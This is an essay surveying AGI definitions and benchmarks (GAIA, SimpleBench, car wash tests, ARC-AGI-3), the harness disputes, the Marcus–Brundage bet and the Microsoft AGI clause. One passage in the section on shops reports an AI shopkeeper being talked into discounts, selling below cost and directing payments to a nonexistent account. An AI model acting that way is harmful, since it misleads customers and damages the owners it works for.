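In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with Winograd schemas, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. Each is a pair of almost identical sentences in which a change of wording alters what a pronoun refers to. The question about the trophy and the suitcase in Hendrycks' test is half of such a pair. In the other half "it" is too small, and so refers to the suitcase. Levesque expected that a program would need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to get both right. The best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58%, not much better than guessing, but by 2019 language models were scoring about 90%.

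Two larger tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, followed in 2019. WinoGrande has about 44,000 questions in Winograd's style, and HellaSwag is the test of plausible endings. Software removed questions from both that models could answer from word patterns alone. People scored 94% on WinoGrande and over 95% on HellaSwag, while the best models of the time scored about 79% and 48%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% and 95.3%. The filtering partly explains this rise, because questions selected for the weaknesses of earlier models may not be hard for later ones.

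### GAIA

By 2023, AI systems were nearing the top scores on many existing tests, and many researchers responded by writing tests that were harder for people. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) argued in *GAIA* for testing systems on tasks that people find easy. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which non-specialists score 34.5% and experts about 90%, but it failed at simple tasks on the web. They proposed that the arrival of AGI depends on a system handling simple real-world questions as reliably as the average person does.

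GAIA has 466 such questions, each with one short answer. One of the easiest requires looking up how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The test-taker has to identify the one who looks smaller, find which astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the fewest minutes in space. No single step is difficult, but a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. People took from 6 minutes on the simplest questions to 17 on the most complex.

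The table combines the human and GPT-4 scores by level, as reprinted in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), with the best entry on GAIA's own leaderboard.

| Questions | People | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | Best entry, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, up to about 5 steps | 93.9% | 30.3% | 97.9% |
| Level 2, about 5 to 10 steps | 91.8% | 9.7% | 91.8% |
| Level 3, any number of steps | 87.3% | 0% | 87.8% |
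| All | 92% | 15% | 93.4% |

The gap that Mialon and colleagues described has closed. The top entry on the leaderboard, which shows only each entrant's best run, combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller models. Scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to its tools. On *GAIA Benchmark*, a separate leaderboard at Princeton, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64% with one agent program and 36% with another.

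The human score is less representative than the phrase "average person" suggests, because it comes from paid annotators who were checking the questions. The team rewrote or dropped about a third of the questions during this process. A random sample of adults, some of whom rarely look anything up online, would probably score lower. The questions also test patience and accuracy more than everyday judgement, since each one specifies exactly what to find and leaves no unstated requirements to infer.

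### SimpleBench

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* uses more than 200 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model notices everyday details. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and misleading wording. In one published example, someone keeps dropping ice cubes into a pan that is frying an egg. The question includes numbers that suggest a calculation, but the correct answer is that no whole cubes are left, because they melt in the hot pan.

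The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. An earlier version of the leaderboard listed GPT-5 Pro at 61.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. The top score has since risen to 81.9%, by Claude Fable.

That leaves people 1.8 points ahead, but according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the human figure comes from only nine people, who each answered some of the questions. If their scores typically differed from the average by 10 points, the average would be uncertain by more than 3 points. The comparison is now a tie, so the title of SimpleBench's report is out of date.

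### Walking to the car wash

Early in 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the post drew hundreds of comments on the forum Hacker News, where people connected it to the frame problem, which McCarthy and a colleague had described in 1969. The problem is that programs fail to identify which unstated facts matter, much as Bar-Hillel had complained.

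Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked each model once, and then ten more times, whether to walk or drive to a car wash to wash a car. Only 11 models correctly chose driving the first time. In the ten repeats, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first attempt, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

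Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to AI models, but it also paid for a large human sample, which many academic tests lack. Of 10,000 people who saw the same question and two buttons, 71.5% correctly chose driving. Some may have clicked carelessly, but random clicking could account for all the wrong answers only if 57% of the people had done it. So the question probably misled a fair number of adults too, though it seems easy once someone has explained it. GPT-5, which was right seven times in ten, did about as well as the public.

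*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines why models fail when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of the seven models tested preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The experimenters then varied the distance and compared the answers with those to a similar question about a coffee shop. For both destinations, the models leaned further towards driving as the distance grew. They were somewhat more likely to choose driving for the car wash at every distance, but the two curves had the same shape. Someone who realises the car has to be there would say "drive" whether the car wash was 10 metres away or 10 kilometres. The models treated this strict requirement as one consideration among several.

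The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings, yet Wunderlich got that answer from it only once in ten tries. One question is not enough to judge a model, so *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 problems of the same type. Each problem describes an impossible plan and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation exercise. The plans include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and paying with a photograph of banknotes.

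Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models but avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. Eight models scored below 30%. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27% of cases, and in another 44% it identified the problem but carried out the task anyway. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models usually answered correctly. A short addition to the instructions also closed much of the gap.

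The models had the facts but did not apply them, which is good evidence that common sense is more than a stock of facts. The results are poor evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected problems that a strong model had failed and say they designed the set to expose weaknesses. A human score on the same problems would help, especially since more than a quarter of the public got the original question wrong.

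### Games without instructions

Most of these tests measure what a system already knows and whether it uses that knowledge. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, designed his ARC tests to measure learning. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

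The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history of the earlier ARC-AGI tests. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. When the harder ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored no more than 3%, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

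Training on similar puzzles may explain some of these results. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't name the test or give the numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training.

In March 2026 it replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, gravity can pull upwards, and clicking on a green support makes it vanish. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine tricks from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects,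 space, motion and purpose. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private and harder.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level, it is

(human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels carry more weight. If a game has five levels, a system that finishes only the first four can earn at most 67%. Squaring makes slow successes almost worthless, so a score below 1% does not mean that a system could do less than a hundredth of what people can.

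The reported launch scores were all very low. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave 0.26% for frontier AI, while an online article by Lao Guo's Learning Space put the best result at 0.37%. ARC Prize's April paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%, perhaps because the foundation had made the scoring slightly more lenient by then.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed. They noticed what a key did but did not work out what it was for. They mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and played accordingly. Sometimes they won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next one. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered.

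Scores then rose faster than on any earlier ARC test. The July and November figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

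### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends back the model's moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes after each move, while OpenAI's adapter also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it becomes too long.

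With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the lowest score was with reasoning switched off. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses an adapter score for Astra and a standard score for Sol. The fair comparison is between their standard scores, 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

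However, Constantin's title goes too far, because some harnesses do contain human solutions. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness that researchers had built for a few of the public games, but it stayed at 0% on another. The adapter includes no strategies and mainly gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts. Human players can also draw on their earlier thoughts, so the adapter score seems the better comparison with people. ARC Prize keeps both scores because it thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The November results are probably adapter scores, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%.

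The harness also shows how much performance depends on memory, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks' test. But the adapter preserves thoughts only within a game, so doing well with it does not show that a player would remember the game next week.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize announced that humans score 100%. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore means that people solved every game that was kept, and no individual is known to have achieved that score. Lao Guo's Learning Space mistakenly took it to mean that all 486 people in the study had solved every game.

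The rule that at least two of ten testers must solve a game allows games that most people can't solve. If only one person in five can solve a game, it still has a 62% chance of passing.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes results for the 25 public games. People made 342 attempts and finished 145 of them, or 42%. The average completion rate per game was 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did.

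Unfinished games still earn partial credit, so a typical score would be above 45%. For five of the games, ARC Prize lists how far each of the ten players got. Under the scoring rule, those players could have averaged at most about 67%, and extra actions would have lowered that average. These five games are also public and easier than the private ones, so even Astra's 62.7% on the private games was probably at least as good as a typical tester's score, and 99.9% is far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* understates its result by describing it as effectively human parity.

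Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so including the testers who got stuck would favour Astra even more. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt.

The human figures may underestimate what people can do. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and testers earned $5 for every game they finished, so they had a reason to abandon a hard game and try another. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. With an hour per game and a reason to persist, more people would surely have finished. But a comparison with an ordinary adult should at least use the testers' actual results.

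The same confusion had arisen over the "100%" human baseline for ARC-AGI-2. The online essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the human testers solved on average about 53% or less of the tasks used to score AI. AI systems passed that level while the official chart still showed humans far ahead. The essay also predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%, but GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%.

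In a post on the forum LessWrong, momom2 compares ARC-AGI-3's human score to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is a fair criticism of the slogan "humans 100%, AI below 1%", but less so of the test itself. At launch the models scored far below even the typical tester, so the gap was real, though ARC Prize exaggerated its size.

### How people and models play

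Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 successful human runs with 119 by language models in specialised harnesses. Both groups drew on familiar things. One player took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, and a model noted a resemblance to peg solitaire.

In half of their runs, people described a rule without its details, for instance that an enemy "follows" the player, and then planned around it. Models did so in 14% of runs and more often recorded exact distances and timings. People were trying things out without a theory to test in 41% of their exploratory moves, compared with 11% for models. On average, models recognised a rule 24 actions after first triggering it, while people needed 91.

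The study leaves out everyone who gave up, so it can't show how often people succeed. It suggests that models reach human-level results on these games in a somewhat different way than people do. The difference could matter where exact measurement is impossible, as with a crying baby or an irritable neighbour. Liu and colleagues recommend future tests that players can't model pixel by pixel.

### Shops and housework

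An ARC game takes a few minutes and has a definite end. Adult life consists largely of longer tasks with no clear end, and there is much less evidence about those.

Running a small shop is one such task. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a while told people to pay into a nonexistent account. Huxiu's Chinese article *GPT-6 Is Already This Strong, So Why Won't We Call It AGI?* (2026) mentions a more recent shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months, fell behind on the rent, and approved employees' leave requests without accounting for the consequences.

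Many new shops run by people lose money, so the losses alone are weak evidence. The mistakes are more informative, because an ordinary adult with no business training knows that rent is due every month and that somebody has to be at the till. But this is a second-hand account of one shop, with no human-run shop for comparison, so generalising from it would be unwise.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities in simulated homes. The set is based on a survey of what people want robots to do for them, which is a better way to choose everyday tasks than looking for things that models get wrong. In a competition at the end of 2025, the winning system scored 26% on 50 of the activities, with partial credit for unfinished ones.

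The 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and the 26% for housework fit Moravec's contrast between reasoning and movement. But the comparison is loose, because the two results are almost a year apart and come from different kinds of system. The household score would also be easier to interpret alongside the score of a person steering the same simulated robot with the same controls.

### Whether each new test moves the goal

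Defenders of the everyday standard have repeatedly published a test that models fail, then published another once models passed it. Critics can point to this pattern, but most of the defenders did not move the goal, because they never promised to accept a pass as proof of general intelligence. Mialon and colleagues called solving GAIA a milestone, and ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not prove AGI.

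If anything with general intelligence would pass a test, then failing it rules out general intelligence, even though passing it proves little. ARC Prize reasoned this way in the spring of 2026, when it released its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But the results fit this argument badly, because most attempts by ordinary people ended before the last level. If ordinary adults have general intelligence, a perfect score can't be a requirement for it. Matching the score of a typical human tester might be, and that spring's models failed to do so.

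New tests can also reveal differences between systems that score nearly the same on older ones. In November 2026 the model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, two points behind GPT-6.2, but it scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6.2 scored 100%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

The method becomes unsound when designers search for failures and treat any they find as decisive. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Taken literally, that condition may never be met. A model that got one in a thousand easy questions wrong would fail about 100 in a pool of 100,000, and a designer could publish those 100 as a test on which the model scores zero. People would do just as badly on a test made of optical illusions. The important figure is how often a system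 fails on tasks drawn from ordinary life, and almost none of these tests measure it.

ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Both are worth measuring, but ordinary adults do neither in a way that a test could easily score. If those tests became the next requirement for AGI, ARC Prize would have replaced the standard of everyday competence with one closer to expert mastery.

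Saturation refutes some specific claims. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded, but Astra needed less than people did. After that result, nobody can reasonably say that the leading models are unable to learn an unfamiliar task quickly. So far, though, they have shown this only in closed, turn-based games that wait for the player and respond the same way every time, limits that ARC Prize lists. Developers also had six months to train on similar games before Astra's release. The private games make memorised solutions unlikely to help, but they don't rule out practice at this kind of game.

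The documented weaknesses on everyday tasks are now fairly specific. Models overlook an unstated requirement when other details distract them, they make poor decisions when they manage something for months, and at the end of 2025 robots in simulated homes still left most chores unfinished. The evidence on unstated requirements is the most systematic, but it is getting old. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and a few months later their successors nearly completed it.

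## How the verdict on current systems changes with the definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

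Neither announcement came with a test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", though it wrongly attributes the phrase to the company's charter. Even if he was using it, the phrase leaves open the same choices as other short definitions, as Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age.

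Brockman had been deliberately vague in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and predicted that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the talk of an era as a historical claim. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without most of the features phones have now, and Astra might similarly begin an era. Bauschard admits that such a claim is hard to disprove.

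Brockman's colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu reports that about a week before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said OpenAI had come 80% of the way. Brockman had given the same figure in April, in *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), an interview at an investors' event. Neither Chen nor Brockman said what the remaining 20% was.

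Huang had already announced AGI in March 2026 on Lex Fridman's podcast, where the test was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he did not mention this test in September, when nobody had yet seen an AI pass it. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had a reason to want people to believe the claim. That is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

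### What the critics said

Gary Marcus, who had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, replied to both men. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but he did not accept success in those games as proof of AGI. He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His reply to Huang was harsher, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

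Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but failures that people had gone looking for would prove little by themselves.

The AGI Society more systematically compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and newer benchmarks such as GAIA and ARC-AGI. The society also listed benchmarks for driving, for robots in unfamiliar places and for scientific discovery by machines. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and many of the listed tests had not been run on Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something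 that its designers cannot explain from how they designed it.

Astra did very well on some tests, but large parts of both the everyday and the expert standard had no results, so the comparison supports neither Huang nor his critics. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that independent researchers thought the record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence. That objection is weak for ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's adapter contained no strategies for the games, but it could be stronger for benchmarks that OpenAI ran itself.

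### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

Marcus also asked whether Astra could do any of the ten tasks in a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected fast progress. They agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that an AI was general. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. They sorted the tasks into three groups.

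| Who could do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the characters' motives; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
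| The most proficient humans | Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays good enough for an Oscar; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had followed robotics less closely and they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. One of the everyday tasks, writing biographies and obituaries, is harder than it looks because a later amendment requires them to match those in *The New York Times*, which pays professionals to write them.

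The threshold of eight makes the list a very demanding form of the expert standard. Someone who did all the everyday tasks and both expert ones would score only six. To reach eight, a system must do at least two of the tasks at the limit of human ability, and hardly any person could do even one of those. A system that did everything else on the list would still need two of the everyday tasks.

Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated adult definition concrete, and writes that such an adult can produce an Oscar-calibre screenplay, though very few can. Forrester is right that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence, but wrong to suggest that Marcus shifted to them after helping with the adult definition, because the bet came ten months before that definition. The fairer complaint is that Marcus has endorsed two standards, and the same machine could easily meet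 one but not the other.

On 3 September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten. For at least two tasks, that now seems too strict:

- **Formal proofs.** In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer can check step by step. Astra then formalised a proof about fluid flow that another OpenAI model had produced. For the bet, a system has to convert proofs from 20 existing papers in different fields without a single failure. Success at that now seems likely, though it is a different exercise from formalising an AI's own work.
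- **New games.** The leading models learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, and those games consist of original puzzles. But "almost any new video game" includes fast action games, which do not wait for the player.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is probably good enough for the scientific discovery task, but people guided that work, and the bet allows "little or no human involvement". Even with all three tasks, a system would be five short of the threshold, though it would not necessarily fail the other seven. The judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which might be $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Few developers have a reason to spend that much on some of the tasks, such as writing obituaries.

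### Ten definitions applied to the same systems

The table applies ten definitions to the best systems of late 2026. Much of the evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, because it has the widest set of published results. "Untested" means that nobody has published the comparison the definition requires.

| Definition | What counts | What it leaves out | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against | Verdict |
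|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General but possibly below human level (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Range of tasks attempted | Level of skill | Models discuss almost any topic and attempt tasks nobody trained them for | Early models could not even attempt tasks that needed lasting memory | Met |
| First stage of AGI (Forrester) | Building tools, learning and collaborating under supervision | Independence | Astra wrote its own software while playing unfamiliar games | It keeps nothing it learned after the session | Met |
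| Human learning efficiency (Chollet) | How little practice a new task takes | Existing skills | Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | The evidence comes from closed games that wait for the player | Untested outside games |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten mental abilities | Jobs and physical skill | GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics, reading and writing | GPT-5 had zero for storing memories | Not met by GPT-5; newer models untested |
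| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The thinking that people can typically do | Expertise | Models match people on GAIA and SimpleBench | Models overlooked unstated requirements in spring 2026 | Untested on the newest models |
| Everyday competence with physical tasks | Coping in homes and other ordinary places | Expertise | Robots complete some simulated chores | The best system scored 26% on household activities at the end of 2025 | Not met |
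| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most paid work, with high autonomy | Unpaid work | Models complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day | Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench; robots do little of the world's manual work | Not met |
| Expert AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Beating 90% of skilled adults at most mental tasks | Physical skill | Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath | Few tests compare models with skilled adults | Untested |
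| Einstein Test (Hassabis) | Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Nearly everything else | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Small models trained on old texts produced no such theory | Untested on strong systems |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Mostly expert and elite work | Physical tasks | Models learn new puzzle games and formalise proofs | Nobody has shown a system doing the other tasks to the judges' standard | Untested |

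Both definitions that the systems meet require little skill. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world and lets a system attempt an open-ended range of tasks. A system can meet Forrester's first stage by working in one domain under close supervision, and many researchers would call such a system narrow. The company still deserves some credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before it applied them to Astra.

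The verdict on the charter depends heavily on the word "autonomous". Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but on tasks of only about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. An employee who failed one job in five would need a supervisor, and most jobs last longer than 70 minutes. Current systems are very unlikely to outperform people, as the charter requires, because they do no physical work and work reliably only for short periods. Someone could still argue for a verdict of "untested", since no benchmark covers most of the economy.

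The most common verdict on current systems is "untested", even though laboratories publish dozens of scores with every release. A developer can run a benchmark in a day, but testing a system against the expert standard requires comparing it with skilled people in many fields, and testing it against the everyday standard requires comparing it with a representative sample of adults. Until someone makes those comparisons, two people who agree on a definition can still reach opposite verdicts because they make different guesses about the results.

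The verdict can depend as much on a test's rules as on the definition. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through its internal weights or by writing in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts. The educated-adult test, by contrast, doesn't allow external notes in its memory section. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57%, and full marks for storing memories would have raised that only to 67%. Allowing notes therefore wouldn't change the verdict on GPT-5, though it could for a later model that was strong at everything else.

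The table gives little support to Brockman's prediction about "most people's AGI threshold", since the systems clearly meet only two of the ten definitions. But researchers wrote nearly all of these definitions, so they may not reflect most people's threshold. Some academics also disagree with the table's more cautious verdicts. Chen and colleagues had already argued in *Nature* that models older than Astra were generally intelligent.

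### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars. According to Huxiu, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted on a clause denying Microsoft the rights to any technology developed after OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI reasoned that AGI would be too important for any one company to own.

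Huxiu complains that the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI never made clear what AGI was. OpenAI could have freed itself by adopting a loose definition. Microsoft would have wanted a strict one, since it brought in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly by selling computing power. A board that accepted Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument could have declared AGI in 2023, while one that used the educated-adult test would have had to wait.

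The companies tried three ways to make the clause workable:

1. In 2023 they added the profit threshold of about $100 billion as a second trigger, which accountants could at least check.
2. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. This stopped OpenAI from judging its own case, but experts disagree about AGI too, so the verdict could have depended on who sat on the panel.
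3. In April 2026 they removed the triggers and put dates in their place. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whatever OpenAI declares.

When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have started a review by the panel and put Microsoft's rights at stake.

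The history of the clause is a good reason not to write an undefined AGI threshold into any contract or law. Dates and revenue are poor measures of intelligence, but parties with opposing interests can agree on whether a date has passed.

### Forecasts that use the same word

Forecasts of AGI are also hard to compare because forecasters define it differently. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Hassabis, who requires the full range of human mental abilities, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within three years. A forecaster quoted in the comments at the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term but expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and likens it to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

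Amodei's description requires more expertise than Legg's, but its date is earlier. If the forecasters agreed about the future and differed only over words, the harder definitions would have the later dates. Either Amodei expects faster progress than Legg does, or he expects machines to master expert fields before they have all the abilities of an ordinary adult. The dates alone don't show which, but an interviewer could find out by asking every forecaster for a date under each definition.

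The forecaster who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 also gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. Together, these forecasts imply about a one in eight chance (25% × 50%) that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI then takes over half of knowledge jobs within ten years, and most of that change could come late in the ten years. A reader at Astral Codex Ten wrongly argued that anyone who believed the forecasts should bet on employment starting to fall in 2027 or 2028, because the reader treated a forecast about what AI will be able to do as a forecast about what employers will do with it.

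### Dropping the word

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a dispute is about more than words. His *Verbal Disputes* (2011) discusses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

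Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed term and have both sides restate their disagreement without it. The dispute was at least partly real if they still disagree about a sentence that was part of the original argument; otherwise, it was probably only about the word. He makes an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express them. "AGI" is probably not one of these, since people on every side can describe the tasks they have in mind.

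When we apply the test to Marcus and Brockman, they still agree that Astra learned unfamiliar games very quickly and is a real advance. They probably disagree about how reliably it can handle open-ended work outside test conditions. Brockman thinks its control of a computer has crossed a threshold, while Marcus expects many failures. This dispute is factual, and a few months of records from ordinary users would do much to settle it.

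Much less of the dispute between Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, remains once the word "general" is removed. Bach says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would learn much better than people do from far less. Agüera y Arcas can agree that current models learn from enormous amounts of text and still say that they can attempt almost anything. Each describes a different property, and both descriptions could be true.

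The dispute between the everyday and expert standards is only partly about how to use the term "general intelligence". If people dropped the term, the question would remain whether a machine that does well in expert fields will also cope with daily life. The evidence suggests that expert scores are an unreliable guide to this. People who accept all the same facts could also still disagree about which abilities matter more, because that depends on what they want a machine for.

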